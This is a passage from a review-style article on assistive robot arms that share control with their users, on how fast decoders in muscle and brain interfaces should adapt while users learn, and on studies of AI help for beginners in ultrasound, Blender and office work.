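The error grows with the distance between the goals until the robot can tell them apart, and then drops sharply. With goals 0.5 m apart, an error of 0.3 m would occur only if the discriminator failed. Below the cap, the error is also smaller than β times the distance, because the robot takes over mainly when the person's command already resembles the old habit, and so overrides less of their effort to reach the new goal.

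The formulas also imply that erratic operation can lead to larger errors later. If the commands in the old recordings had been three times as spread out, the robot would classify a wider range of behaviour as familiar. With goals 0.3 m apart, β would stay at the cap and the error would rise from 4.5 cm to 18 cm. A beginner's recordings are likely to be more erratic than an expert's, so a robot that learns from a beginner may be slower to detect when that person wants something new.

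In simulations, the measured errors closely matched the formula when β was below the cap. When β was at the cap, the errors were smaller than predicted, so β times the distance is best read as an upper limit on the average error.

### Trials of SARI

Jonnavittula and colleagues ran three studies with real users. In the first, ten people from Virginia Tech steered a robot arm with a joystick. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) had already reported this study. The researchers measured effort as the time a participant spent steering divided by the average time the task took.

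Participants began by reaching for a notepad and a roll of tape. The researchers had already trained SARI on these tasks, and they compared it with unassisted steering and with a program that had a fixed list containing both objects. SARI and the program both reduced effort, and they did not differ significantly.

The participants then taught SARI two new tasks, reaching for a cup and opening a drawer. They did each one nine times, and the software retrained after every three. At first they had to steer throughout, but their effort fell after three to six repetitions. By six, it was significantly lower for the drawer than with unassisted steering. One participant said that by the end they had stopped helping and the arm kept going in the right direction. When participants returned to the notepad and tape, a model trained on all the tasks required about as little effort as one trained on a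 single task, so learning new tasks had not made the robot worse at the old ones.

This is good evidence that an arm can learn a task from a handful of ordinary attempts, but not that those attempts have to come from the person it is helping. The researchers did not test a model trained on somebody else's recordings, which might have opened the drawer just as well.

The second study used expert recordings to save time, so the robot's help was the same for everyone. Ten new participants dropped a lemon into a pan, poured from a soup can and stirred with a spatula, with β capped at 0.6. The researchers compared SARI with CASA, another method that learns from demonstrations. On tasks the robot had learned, participants spent a smaller share of the time steering with SARI, and the robot worked against their commands less often. On new tasks, CASA's average β stayed close to the cap, which means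 it treated the new task as an old one almost throughout, while SARI's β was significantly lower. Participants took longer on these tasks with CASA than they did unassisted. Nine of the ten participants preferred SARI.

The third study was a one-hour pilot with a disabled person who uses robot arms every day. The participant operated the arm remotely through a web page, using their wheelchair's joystick. Both SARI and CASA reduced the share of time the participant spent steering on two tasks the robot already knew, and SARI opposed the participant less than CASA did. This study also used expert recordings. It included six attempts in total, so it shows only that the method can work for such a user.

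### When the right goal is not on the list

During the first study, the researchers also showed what happens when a user attempts a task that is not on a program's fixed list of goals. The user tried to open the drawer, but the list contained only the notepad and the tape. The robot's help was useful at first because the drawer was next to the notepad. When the user turned towards the drawer, the robot kept pulling towards the notepad and did not return control. The arm got stuck between the two, much as in the calculation above.

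The program's confidence rose because its probabilities had to add up to 100% across the goals on its list. Suppose it starts with the notepad and the tape at 50% each, and each command towards the drawer is three times as likely from someone who wants the notepad as from someone who wants the tape. The notepad's probability rises to 75% after one command, 90% after two and 96% after three. The commands are good evidence against the tape, but the program counts them as evidence for the notepad. SARI's discriminator avoids this by also checking whether the behaviour resembles anything in its records.

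Jonnavittula and colleagues give only one example of this deadlock, but Belsare and colleagues measured a similar failure with 18 people. They had to grasp an object that stood behind and between two others, and the program's list included only the other two. The researchers had designed the task to be easy by hand and hard for the program. With the program's help, people took longer and used the joystick more than without it. They rated their trust in the robot at 2.06 out of 7, compared with 4.33 for unassisted steering, and their frustration at 5.28, compared with 1.61. Nobody preferred this assisted version. One participant said the robot was in an infinite loop, because it kept switching between the two wrong objects.

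In another task, where the list was complete, the same program required significantly less joystick input than unassisted steering, so the missing goal was the main problem. When the robot found objects with a camera on its hand instead of using a list, trust in the grasping task rose to 5.06. But three of the 18 participants preferred to steer without help in every task, including the one where the program had complete information.

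### Scaling help to certainty

SARI sets β according to how familiar the user's behaviour is, while several systems from 2026 set it according to how certain their estimate of the goal is. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) prove that under certain assumptions the best weight falls as uncertainty about the goal rises, and rises as obstacles leave less room for error. Their system, BRACE, sets the weight using the probabilities of all possible goals rather than only the most likely one.

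Considering every goal helps most when the robot is unsure which one the person wants and the goals call for different amounts of help. In an invented example, the person wants a small pill bottle with probability 55% and a large glass with probability 45%. The best weight is 0.8 for the bottle and 0.2 for the glass, and the penalty for a wrong weight is the square of the error. A system that assumes the person wants the bottle uses 0.8, and its expected penalty is 0.45 × 0.6² = 0.162. A system that considers both goals uses the probability-weighted average, 0.53, and its expected penalty is 0.089. If the bottle's probability were 95%, the expected penalties would be 0.018 and 0.017.

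Twelve people tested BRACE by steering a cursor around obstacles to a target. The average weight rose from 0.28 at the start of an attempt to 0.74 as the target became clear. With BRACE, participants succeeded in 98.3% of attempts and took 3.3 seconds, compared with 72.1% and 8.4 seconds unassisted. When they set the weight themselves, which made the help adaptable instead of adaptive, they succeeded in 86.8% of attempts and took 4.5 seconds.

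BRACE had the locations of all the possible targets and a separate program that could plan a near-ideal path to each, advantages a household robot would lack. The tests with robot arms used simulated users. BRACE responds to the present situation and has not learned any one person's habits, so its results show the value of well-timed help, which a new user would also get.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler rule, in which the robot's weight in the shared control depends on its confidence and its distance from the goal. In the experiments, the weight was 0.4 when confidence was 60% or less, or when the goal was far away. Close to the goal, the weight rose steadily with confidence, to 0.6 at 80% and 0.8 at 100%. If the user let go of the joystick, the robot took over completely.

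Fifteen people used this rule to steer an arm to one of two boxes 8 cm apart. They used 27% less joystick input when the arm moved in a way that made its chosen box obvious. Both versions used the same rule for the weight, so the reduction came from showing the robot's intention, and the comparison did not test whether the rule itself helps. Liu and colleagues also did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong, a case in which scaling help to certainty does not protect the user. In the simple model above, a weight of 0.8 would then leave the arm 6.4 cm from the box the user wanted and 1.6 cm from the other one.

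### Suggesting goals as the task unfolds

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) deals with the missing goal more directly. Its system, which comes from the same laboratory as SARI, uses a language model to generate likely goals instead of relying on a fixed list. The model works from a description of the scene and the user's actions so far. Once the user has opened the oven, for example, it may generate the goal of putting food inside. The software runs the model many times in parallel and generally keeps the goals that come up more than once. It then updates their probabilities by comparing the user's commands with the movement each goal would require.

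The robot does not help until one goal's probability passes 80%, and then its commands get a weight of only 0.1. If the user's commands point more than 90 degrees away from every proposed movement, the robot stops helping and the language model tries again. This test would miss a new goal close to a proposed one, though the low weight limits the harm.

The systems' highest weights show how differently their designers balanced helping the operator against the risk of a confident mistake. The last column gives the simple model's result for a wrong goal 0.5 m from the right one.

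| System | What raises the robot's weight | Highest weight while the user steers | Distance from the right goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARI, second study | Familiar behaviour | 0.6 | 30 cm |
| Belsare and colleagues | Commands towards a goal, and closeness to it | 0.8 | 40 cm |
| Liu and colleagues | Confidence in a goal, and closeness to it | 0.8 | 40 cm |
| Fu and colleagues | Probability of a goal above 80% | 0.1 | 5 cm |

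Like SARI, the system of Fu and colleagues learns from use. It records how the user completes each task, and a language model turns the recording into a short program for helping next time. Twelve people tried it on tasks for which it had no programs at first, so they had to steer throughout the first run. By the third run, every attempt succeeded. Tasks took about as long as with unassisted steering, but participants spent less of that time steering. Eleven of the 12 preferred this system to unassisted steering and to two other kinds of assistance.

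### Muscle-controlled help at home

These experiments mostly involved people who could use a joystick, working in a laboratory for about an hour. For *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) spent 12 days in the home of a 39-year-old man with no movement or feeling in his hands after a spinal cord injury. He wore a fabric sleeve on each forearm, with 128 electrodes that picked up faint muscle signals when he tried to move his wrists. An algorithm called a decoder recognised the gesture he was attempting from these signals and turned it into commands for a wheeled robot with an arm.

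The robot could help him line up its arm with an object. He named the object aloud, so the software didn't have to infer his goal from his steering. The system also combined the commands differently, adding the robot's correction to the user's command without reducing the strength of that command. The formula is u = u_h + α·u_a, where u_h is the user's command, u_a is the robot's correction and α rises with the system's confidence. In the simple model, this leaves an error of α ÷ (1 + α) times the distance between the goals. With goals 0.5 m apart and α at 0.6, the error is 19 cm instead of 30 cm. Even with the robot's correction at full strength, the error can't exceed half the distance.

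The robot could also plan a route to another room, but it followed the route only while the operator signalled it to move. If he signalled a turn in the opposite direction to the planned one, the robot followed his command.

The help made the most difference on a long trip. The user took 738 seconds to drive the robot to the kitchen and pick up a drink without help (one trial), and an average of 517 seconds with help (two trials). Some of that saving may have come from practice, since his unassisted time for a simpler task, drinking from a cup, fell by about 33 seconds a day. For nearby objects, he was sometimes just as fast without help. In one trial the software mistook a two-coloured cup for its lid, which was partly why the assisted attempt was 75 seconds slower. Yang and colleagues present the results as evidence that the system is feasible, and one user and so few trials can't support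 a stronger claim.

The system adapted to this man's muscle signals but did not learn how he fetched a drink. The decoder recognised five gestures reliably on his left arm but not on his right, so after five days the researchers reduced the right arm's set to three. The decoder's accuracy on that arm averaged 98% over the following week. Performance could drop whenever a sleeve slipped or the contact with his skin changed, so the researchers retrained the decoder about twice a day.

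## How fast a system should adapt while its user is still learning

The man who tested the muscle-controlled robot at home was getting better at using it while the researchers retrained its decoder about twice a day. He was changing his signals to suit the decoder while the updates changed the decoder to suit his signals. Engineers call this mutual adjustment co-adaptation. But an update may suit a way of working that the user has already dropped, partly because of the previous update.

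A designer could avoid this by keeping the decoder fixed. *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control* (Madduri, Burden and Orsborn, 2023) explains that people who practise with a fixed decoder can form a lasting skill. But learning can take hours or days, and a fixed decoder can't follow signals that drift. An adaptive decoder gets a new user started sooner, and some brain implants have worked consistently for months with one. Its success still depends on what the user can do. In a study of 168 novices using brain signals recorded from the scalp, 22% could not achieve efficient control even with an adaptive decoder.

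Theorists disagree about whether adaptation has any advantage in principle. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, found that under their assumptions, co-adaptation can't beat the best fixed decoder used by someone who learns perfectly. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) shows that co-adaptation can do better under other, mild assumptions. In practice, designers rarely know the best decoder for a new user in advance, and people don't learn perfectly. Most systems therefore have to adapt at least a little, and the designer has to choose how fast.

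### Two learners correcting the same error

A toy model shows why the speed of adaptation matters. Suppose an interface's output is h × d, where h is the strength of the user's signal and d is the decoder's gain, the number that multiplies the signal. The target output is 1, so the error is e = 1 − hd. After each attempt, the user changes h by α × e and the decoder changes d by γ × e, where α and γ are their learning rates.

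When h and d are both close to 1, the user's correction raises the output by about αe and the decoder's raises it by about γe. The next error is therefore

e − αe − γe = (1 − α − γ)e

The error shrinks if α + γ is between 0 and 2. Otherwise it stays the same size or grows.

| User's rate (α) | Decoder's rate (γ) | Each step multiplies the error by | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overshoots, then settles |
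| 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Overshoots, then settles |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −2 | Overshoots further each time |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Keeps overshooting by the same amount |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Settles without overshooting |

If the user and the decoder both adapt at a rate of 1.5, an error of 0.1 becomes about −0.2, then 0.4, though it would die out if only one of them were adapting. If both adapt at a rate of 1, each corrects the whole error, so together they overshoot by the same amount, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction. A designer who tested the decoder on a user who never changed would think a rate of 1 was ideal, because it would remove the error in a single step.

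The rates also determine how much the user learns. Since the user and the decoder respond to the same errors, the user makes a share α ÷ (α + γ) of the total correction. If both rates are 0.1, the user makes half of it. If the decoder's rate is 0.9 instead, the user makes only a tenth. With the faster decoder, the output becomes accurate sooner, but the user learns less.

In *A mathematical model for the two-learners problem*, Müller, Vidaurre and colleagues (2017) simulated a fuller version of this situation. The two learners easily stalled or got out of step at some settings, but converged quickly when the machine's learning rate was in the middle of the range. Unlike in the toy model, the best range depended little on the human's learning. When people then steered a cursor whose movements were distorted, mid-range rates again gave the best performance and ratings.

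### A cursor driven by forearm muscles

A University of Washington team tested how a decoder's adaptation rate affects people who are learning to use it. The team described the study in a preprint, *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues, 2024), and later published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026). The experiment's details come from the lead researcher's doctoral thesis, *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024).

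Fourteen volunteers, none with a known movement disorder, each wore 64 electrodes on one forearm. Their muscle signals set the speed and direction of a cursor, which they used to follow a target along an unpredictable path. Nobody told them which movements to make. Some used the wrist like a joystick, while others clenched their fists or pointed a finger. Each person did 16 trials of five minutes.

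Every trial began with a random decoder, so participants might have little control at first. About every 20 seconds, the software worked out which decoder would have best moved the cursor towards the target, given the muscle signals it had just recorded. It could do this without a separate calibration because it knew where the target was and assumed the participant was trying to reach it. It then mixed the newly fitted decoder with the old one:

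next decoder = w × newly fitted decoder + (1 − w) × old decoder

The value of w was 0.25 in the slow version and 0.75 in the fast one. Both updated equally often, but the fast one changed much more each time. After three updates, or about a minute, the starting decoder still made up 42% of the mixture in the slow version and under 2% in the fast one.

Participants' tracking improved significantly more during a trial with the slow decoder than with the fast one. The researchers also estimated each person's encoder, a formula relating their muscle signals to the positions and speeds of the target and cursor. Encoders changed more with the slow decoder, and the encoder and decoder together came closer to the combination that would track the target perfectly.

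Madduri interprets this as the fast decoder disrupting people's learning, but also mentions that random error could have made it track worse even if nobody had been learning. Muscle signals fluctuate, so each newly fitted decoder contains some random error, and the fast decoder takes on more of it. If the errors in successive fits were independent, the fast decoder would carry about twice as much random error as the slow one. The experiment had no trials with a fixed decoder, so it can't separate the two explanations or show that slow adaptation was better than none.

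The estimates of what users learned are also uncertain. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, proves that when a decoder keeps changing, a user who adapts and one who doesn't can produce identical encoder estimates. This can happen if the user's adaptation affects how they would respond in situations that didn't come up during the recording. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of brain implants that restore speech, recommends that researchers report the user's improvement separately from the model's.

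Another result gives better evidence that people learned. Participants tracked the target more accurately in the second half of the session than in the first, both midway through each trial and at its end. Both halves included the same decoder conditions, and the decoder started afresh in every trial, so its earlier adaptation could not explain the improvement. This result shows that people learned during the session, but not whether they learned more with one of the two decoders than with the other.

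The results suggest an upper limit on the adaptation rate, but do not show that slower is always better. In pilot tests with w at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, only the highest value made control worse. The limit may depend on the user. Madduri notes that many successful brain implants adapt rapidly, perhaps because their users are more experienced than her participants. Her colleagues have tried adjusting the rate to each person, but it isn't clear whether to raise or lower it as control improves. Faster adaptation might bring the decoder to its best settings sooner, while slower adaptation gives the user more time to master the current ones.

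### Moving effort between the user and the decoder

The Washington team had used game theory to predict how the decoder's settings would affect its users. Their model treats the user and the decoder as two players, each trying to minimise its own cost. In the notation of the toy model, the costs are

user's cost = (1 − hd)² + λ_h·h²

decoder's cost = (1 − hd)² + λ_d·d²

Each player's objective penalizes both the error and that player's own effort. The user's effort is the strength of the muscle signals, and the decoder's is the size of its gains. The weights λ_h and λ_d set how much the user's and the decoder's effort count, respectively.

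Without these penalties, a signal of 2 with a gain of 0.5 is as good as a signal of 0.5 with a gain of 2, because both produce an output of 1. In that case, as in the toy model, the sum of the two learning rates determines whether the error shrinks. With penalties, the players can settle at a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither can do better by changing alone.

Suppose both penalties are 0.01. At equilibrium, h and d are both 0.995 and the output is 0.99. If the designer raises the decoder's penalty to 0.04, d falls to 0.7 and h rises to 1.4. The output drops only to 0.98, but the user must produce a signal about 40% stronger. Changing the decoder's penalty shifts effort between the user and the decoder with almost no loss of accuracy.

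The experiment tested this by making the decoder's penalty ten times higher in half the trials. Tracking accuracy did not differ significantly, but the decoder's gains were smaller and participants' estimated effort rose, as the model predicted. The extra effort did not fully make up for the smaller gains, so the cursor moved more slowly. With the lower penalty, some people relaxed their muscles and kept the cursor at about the same speed, others kept up their effort and moved it faster, and some did a bit of each. The model's measure of error did not capture this preference for speed or ease.

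The researchers also tried two random starting decoders, one with only positive gains and one with only negative gains. The choice had no significant effect on tracking and only a slight effect on the final combinations of encoder and decoder. It could have determined how a person ended up controlling the cursor, because the model has two mirror-image equilibria, since reversing the signs of both h and d leaves the output unchanged. Madduri suggests that people may have preferences about how their movements should control a cursor.

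Shifting effort to the user could be useful in rehabilitation. Sam Burden, one of the study's senior researchers, told Gillam that an interface could draw out muscle activity that people find hard to produce when instructed to. The same setting could tire someone who only wants to move a cursor, and the fatigue would be hard to detect from their accuracy.

### When a faster AI helps the person

Faster adaptation can also benefit the user. In an invented example, a person sets one dial, h, and an AI sets another, m. The AI's objective is to match m to h. The person wants h to be 1 and m to be 0, and tries to minimise (h − 1)² + m².

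If the AI moves very slowly, its dial seems fixed, so the person's best choice is to turn their own to 1. The AI gradually follows to 1, and they reach the Nash equilibrium, where the person's cost is 1. If the AI copies every move at once, the person soon notices that turning up their dial also turns up the AI's. Their best choice is now 0.5, which gives a cost of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. This is the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the person chooses first, taking into account how the AI will respond.

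*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people behave this way. Participants recruited online moved a mouse to keep a circle as small as possible. The circle's size showed their cost, which depended on both the mouse's position and the AI's current action. The AI repeatedly adjusted its action to reduce its own, different cost. Each trial lasted 25 seconds, and 30 people played each version of the game.

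In the main version, the mouse's coordinates ran from −1 to 1. The Nash equilibrium was at −0.25 on both axes and the Stackelberg equilibrium at +0.25. When the AI's adaptation rate was 0.001, people typically finished near the Nash equilibrium. At 0.01 they finished near the middle, and at 0.1 near the Stackelberg equilibrium. The quantity they were trying to minimize fell as the AI adapted faster.

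Another 30 people saw a small map around the cursor that showed their cost at nearby positions if the AI's action stayed the same. Their choices moved towards the Nash equilibrium. The map was accurate for a slow AI but misleading for a fast one, which would have changed its action by the time the person got there. Extra information can lead people to ignore how a system will respond to them.

"Fast" means different things in the two experiments, so the benefit of a fast AI in this game doesn't necessarily conflict with the harm from the fast decoder in Washington. The game's AI followed one rule throughout a trial, and at high rates people could see its response almost immediately. The Washington decoder changed its own rule, so the same muscle movement might have a different effect a minute later. A system may be able to respond quickly without disrupting learning if its rule stays the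 same, though neither experiment tested this directly.

An AI that changes its rule can also make the outcome worse for the person. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, found the shift between the two equilibria in an experiment with 20 people. In another experiment, with 20 different people, the AI's rule was to set its action to a multiple of the person's. Each player had a score to keep as low as possible. Without any model of what the person wanted, the AI compared its own score under two slightly different multiples, moved towards the better one and repeated the process. People's actions shifted to where the AI's score was lowest, and their own scores rose, even though they were choosing the best response to each rule.

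### Users who plan around the help

People also adapt to shared control deliberately. Software that infers a user's goal from their commands usually assumes that the user steers the same way with help as without it. *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) tested this assumption with a computer game and a robot arm.

In the game, 24 people used arrow keys to steer a very fast ball into moving bubbles. They played once alone, once with the software contributing half of the movement, and once with the software contributing all of it. In the last version, the software used the key presses only to guess which bubble the player wanted. Scores rose with each increase in help.

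The players' strategies changed too. When they had full control, 16 described specific tactics, such as moving along diagonals. With half the control, more aimed at clusters of bubbles or steered in a general direction. One player "stopped caring about accuracy since the system took care of it". When the software moved the ball, 10 players described pressing keys at random and eight said they did very little. The recorded key presses supported these accounts, since players changed direction less with each increase in help.

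Software that treats every command as evidence of a goal can infer the wrong goal from random key presses. A system that learns from its users, as SARI does, could also learn the wrong thing from their corrections. If someone steers left to counter a robot that pulls right, the system may infer that they wanted to go left.

For the second study, Aronson and Short set up a robot arm in a public walkway and invited 30 people to pick up a cup of sweets. The "assistance" pulled the arm towards points where there was no cup. With the arbitration weight at 0.5, people succeeded in 42 of their first 120 attempts. For those who had succeeded at most once in four tries, the researchers then made the task easier by halving the arm's speed and lowering the weight to 0.2. This group succeeded in 61 of its next 64 attempts. Five people who had done well moved to a weight of 0.8 and a faster arm, and still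 succeeded in half of their attempts.

Some participants found places where the arm would hover almost by itself, then started its descent from there. Others moved the joystick first to see how the arm responded. Participants did slightly better in later attempts at each difficulty level than in earlier ones, averaging 0.3 more successes. Since nobody used the arm without the misleading assistance, some of the improvement may have come from ordinary practice with the joystick. The tasks were also simple, and some participants had watched others before taking their turn.

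These strategies depend on the software responding consistently. The robot's proposed goals were wrong, but they stayed in the same places for four attempts at a time, so people could learn to work around them. If the software had moved the goals between attempts, a hovering point that someone had found might have stopped working.

### Starting from other people's signals

Slow adaptation leaves a new user with a bad decoder for longer. One solution is to start with a better decoder. In the toy model, suppose h starts at 1 and both learning rates are 0.1. Bringing the error below 0.05 then takes 11 corrections if d starts at 0.6, but only four if it starts at 0.9. The user also has less to learn, and less of what they learn will be a response to a decoder that is about to change.

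Designers can get this head start by training a model on many people's signals, so that it learns what signals for the same gesture have in common and how they tend to vary. They then personalise the model by training it further on some of the new user's data. A few examples can be enough because the model already recognises the gesture and has to learn only how this person's version differs. The Washington decoder, by contrast, had to learn 128 gains from scratch in every trial.

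Meta has built a wristband that picks up the electrical activity of the muscles at the wrist and turns gestures and handwriting movements into commands. According to *Demo: Meta Reality Labs neural wrist band*, its decoding models were trained on data from thousands of people and work for a new user without individual calibration. In *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, *Nature*, 2025), people who had not contributed to the training data wrote at a median of 20.9 words per minute with the general model. Personalising the handwriting model improved its decoding performance by 16%.

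So most of the wristband's usefulness to a newcomer comes from other people's data, and the 16% is the added benefit of fitting the model to one person. That figure measures how well the model reads a person's signals, not what the person learns by using it. If the designers personalise the model only once, the user can then practise with a fixed decoder, which avoids most of the two-learner problem. Meta also has a stake in the Washington research. Its Reality Labs division helped fund the study, and Amy Orsborn, the other senior researcher, is a scientific adviser there.

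A general model may be less useful to someone whose signals are unlike those in its training data, such as a person with a spinal cord injury. These users may need a decoder fitted mainly to themselves, but fitting one doesn't have to take long. *MyoGestic*, a 2025 study, included four people with spinal cord injuries and three with amputations. All seven could produce several distinct control signals less than 10 minutes after the researchers explained the experiment.

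Even a well-fitted decoder may need updates as electrodes move or signals drift. Madduri suggests that the decoder could first follow the user to get them started, then gradually lead them towards a better way of controlling the device. These later changes would have to be slow enough for the user to keep up, and might also affect how much the user trusts the system.

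## How well non-experts perform with the system's help

Like Meta's general wristband model, many systems that help non-experts do expert work are not fitted to individual users. To judge how much a system helped, and why, a reader needs to know who the non-experts were, how much training they had, what the researchers compared them with, and whether the system had adapted to each person's past use.

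In August 2025, a US Army National Guard sergeant who was not a pilot commanded a Black Hawk helicopter from a tablet after less than an hour's training. According to Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Soldier Becomes First to Plan and Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025), the sergeant planned and ran a resupply mission from a Coast Guard boat on Lake Huron, 70 nautical miles away. He then had the helicopter circle over the lake while soldiers on board made two parachute drops. In another part of the exercise, the helicopter hovered by itself while soldiers attached a 2,900-pound water tank.

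The sergeant decided where the helicopter should go and what it should do there, and the autopilot flew it. The software supplied the piloting expertise and would have flown the same way for anyone. Lockheed Martin, which makes the helicopter, describes no adaptation to him, does not compare him with a trained pilot, and gives no count of failed attempts. Forces News' *US reservist flies a Black Hawk like a drone* adds that the technology is still in testing. The demonstration shows that a newcomer can command the helicopter when everything works, but not what he could have done if the autopilot had failed.

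### Heart scans by beginners

Controlled trials of AI-guided ultrasound better show how close beginners get to experts. To scan a heart, the operator has to hold the probe at exactly the right place and angle, which normally takes years to learn. In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) tested HeartFocus, a program that guides the operator's hand. An oval on the screen shows where the probe is, and an arrow shows where it should be. When the image is good enough, the program records it automatically.

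Eight nurses who had never used ultrasound trained for half a day and practised on up to nine patients. Each then scanned 30 patients with the program's help. Experienced sonographers and cardiologists scanned the same 240 patients without it. Five other cardiologists judged the images without knowing who had taken them.

| What the images had to be good enough for | Nurses with AI | Experts without AI |
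|---|---|---|
| Judging the size and function of the left ventricle, the size of the right ventricle, and whether there was fluid around the heart | 100% | 100% |
| Judging how each part of the left ventricle's wall moves | 95.4% | 100% |
| Judging the tricuspid valve | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Judging the width of the large vein from the lower body | 78.3% | 98.3% |
| Diagnostic quality of single clips, averaged over ten standard views | 90.3% | 99.2% |

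The first row is the trial's main result. The nurses' scans were good enough to answer the most important basic questions, but those questions were too easy to show a difference between the nurses and the experts. The difference appears in the single clips, where out of 2,400 attempts, the nurses failed to get a usable clip 232 times and the experts 19 times.

The trial had no group of nurses scanning without the AI, so it can't show how much of the nurses' success came from the AI and how much from their training and practice. DESKi, the company that makes HeartFocus, funded the trial and employed four of the researchers.

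In two small experiments, 14 novices, mostly first-year emergency doctors, had 20 minutes of teaching and then scanned three people with and without AI, in random order. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users* (2026) tested a program that labelled the parts of the heart, graded the image and recommended improvements. The program improved the images taken by ten doctors with more experience, but not those taken by the novices. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant Window Acquisition* (2026) tested a program that only labelled organs and graded the image, and found no immediate benefit for scans of the abdomen. A beginner who learns that an image is poor may not know which way to move the probe.

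The review *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2026) cites more favourable results from randomised trials, in which real-time guidance made beginners faster or improved their heart images. The benefit probably depends on what the program tells the operator to do and whether the operator has had enough practice to do it.

In everyday rural practice, beginners have done less well than the nurses in the HeartFocus trial. Wright, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, gave six nurses, two doctors and two Aboriginal health workers in Australia two half-days of training, plus online lessons and mentoring. The trainees scanned 181 patients using a different guidance program from HeartFocus. Images taken from beside the breastbone were good enough in 72% of patients, and those from near the tip of the heart in 55%.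 Only 81 patients (45%) had good images from both positions. Wright and colleagues concluded that the method is suitable for occasional use where no sonographer is available, but not for routinely replacing sonographers.

Some of these patients may have been hard for anyone to scan, and no expert scanned them for comparison. Images were worse in larger patients and in those with high blood pressure. Operators got better results after their first ten scans, which the researchers interpret as a learning curve. But the doctors did 61% of the scans, and experience and profession overlapped so closely that the data could hardly separate their effects. When the researchers allowed for differences between operators, the number of scans an operator had done no longer predicted image quality.

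Capturing a good image is only part of an expert's job. In the HeartFocus trial, cardiologists still had to interpret the scans. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) similarly notes that an earlier trial with the same design measured whether images were adequate, but not whether they led to correct diagnoses or helped patients.

### A simpler Blender for each task

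TaskLens (Liu and Sra, 2026) helps beginners use Blender, a professional 3D modelling and animation program whose tools are scattered across menus, modes and keyboard shortcuts. The user types in a task, and a language model breaks it into stages, chooses the tools needed for each stage and rates each tool as basic, intermediate or advanced. The model then writes code for a new Blender panel that groups the tools by stage. Pointing at a tool brings up a short explanation of the idea behind it, and labels show where to find the tool in Blender's standard interface.

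Liu and Sra tested two of these panels with 32 people who had little or no 3D experience. Half used a panel and half used ordinary Blender, and everyone could watch a tutorial video. One task was to flatten the surface of a cube so that a picture could be wrapped around it, and the other was to animate a walking figure.

Everyone finished, including the people using ordinary Blender. The cube took an average of 12.7 minutes with the panel and 15.1 without it, a difference that was not significant on its own. The animation took an average of 20.4 minutes with the panel and 25.0 without it, a significant difference. People using the panel also reported less effort and relied less on the video as they went on.

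These results show that a beginner can work about a fifth faster with a panel made for the task, but not that the beginner worked like an expert. The study used questionnaires to measure how well participants performed and learned concepts, and did not report independent ratings of the finished work. Eight experienced Blender users also tried TaskLens, but they did harder versions of the tasks and only with the panel available, so the beginners' results can't be compared with theirs. Some of the experienced users bypassed the panel and used keyboard shortcuts they already knew.

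TaskLens fitted the panel to the task, so everyone doing the same task had the same panel. The panel was also adaptable, because users chose whether to see the more advanced tools. A good teacher might have designed an equally useful panel by hand, but not in the one or two minutes that TaskLens takes.

### New workers and experienced workers

The largest studies of AI help come from offices and customer service. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises the final version, which covered 5,172 agents. On average, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour with the assistant. The gain was 30–34% for new or less skilled agents and small for the most experienced. AI Native Landscape,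 a website that summarises such research, reports that agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. However, someone with six months in the job may not be an expert.

Cruces and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants read an email from an imaginary boss, used several documents to work out what had gone wrong in the business, and wrote a reply proposing a solution. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The scores below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary, and zero is the less educated group's average without AI.

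| Group | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less than half of a college course, or none | 0 | 1.24 |
| More than half of a college course | 0.55 | 1.38 |

The assistant closed about three-quarters of the gap between the groups. With it, the less educated group scored well above the more educated group working alone. But the researchers designed the task to need no specialist knowledge, so the experiment shows that AI can make up for some general education. It did not test whether AI can make up for years in a profession.

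Other studies suggest the opposite. Cruces and colleagues review a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains were concentrated among experienced developers. In another study they review, AI business advice had no significant average effect on Kenyan entrepreneurs, because it helped those who were already doing well and hurt those who were not. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, by Anand and Idan (2026), reports a randomised experiment in which people studied a technical subject with or without a language model. How much they gained from the model depended on how well they could draw out, filter and check its answers, and people who did this badly gained little or even did worse. Their grades and prior knowledge did not predict their gains.

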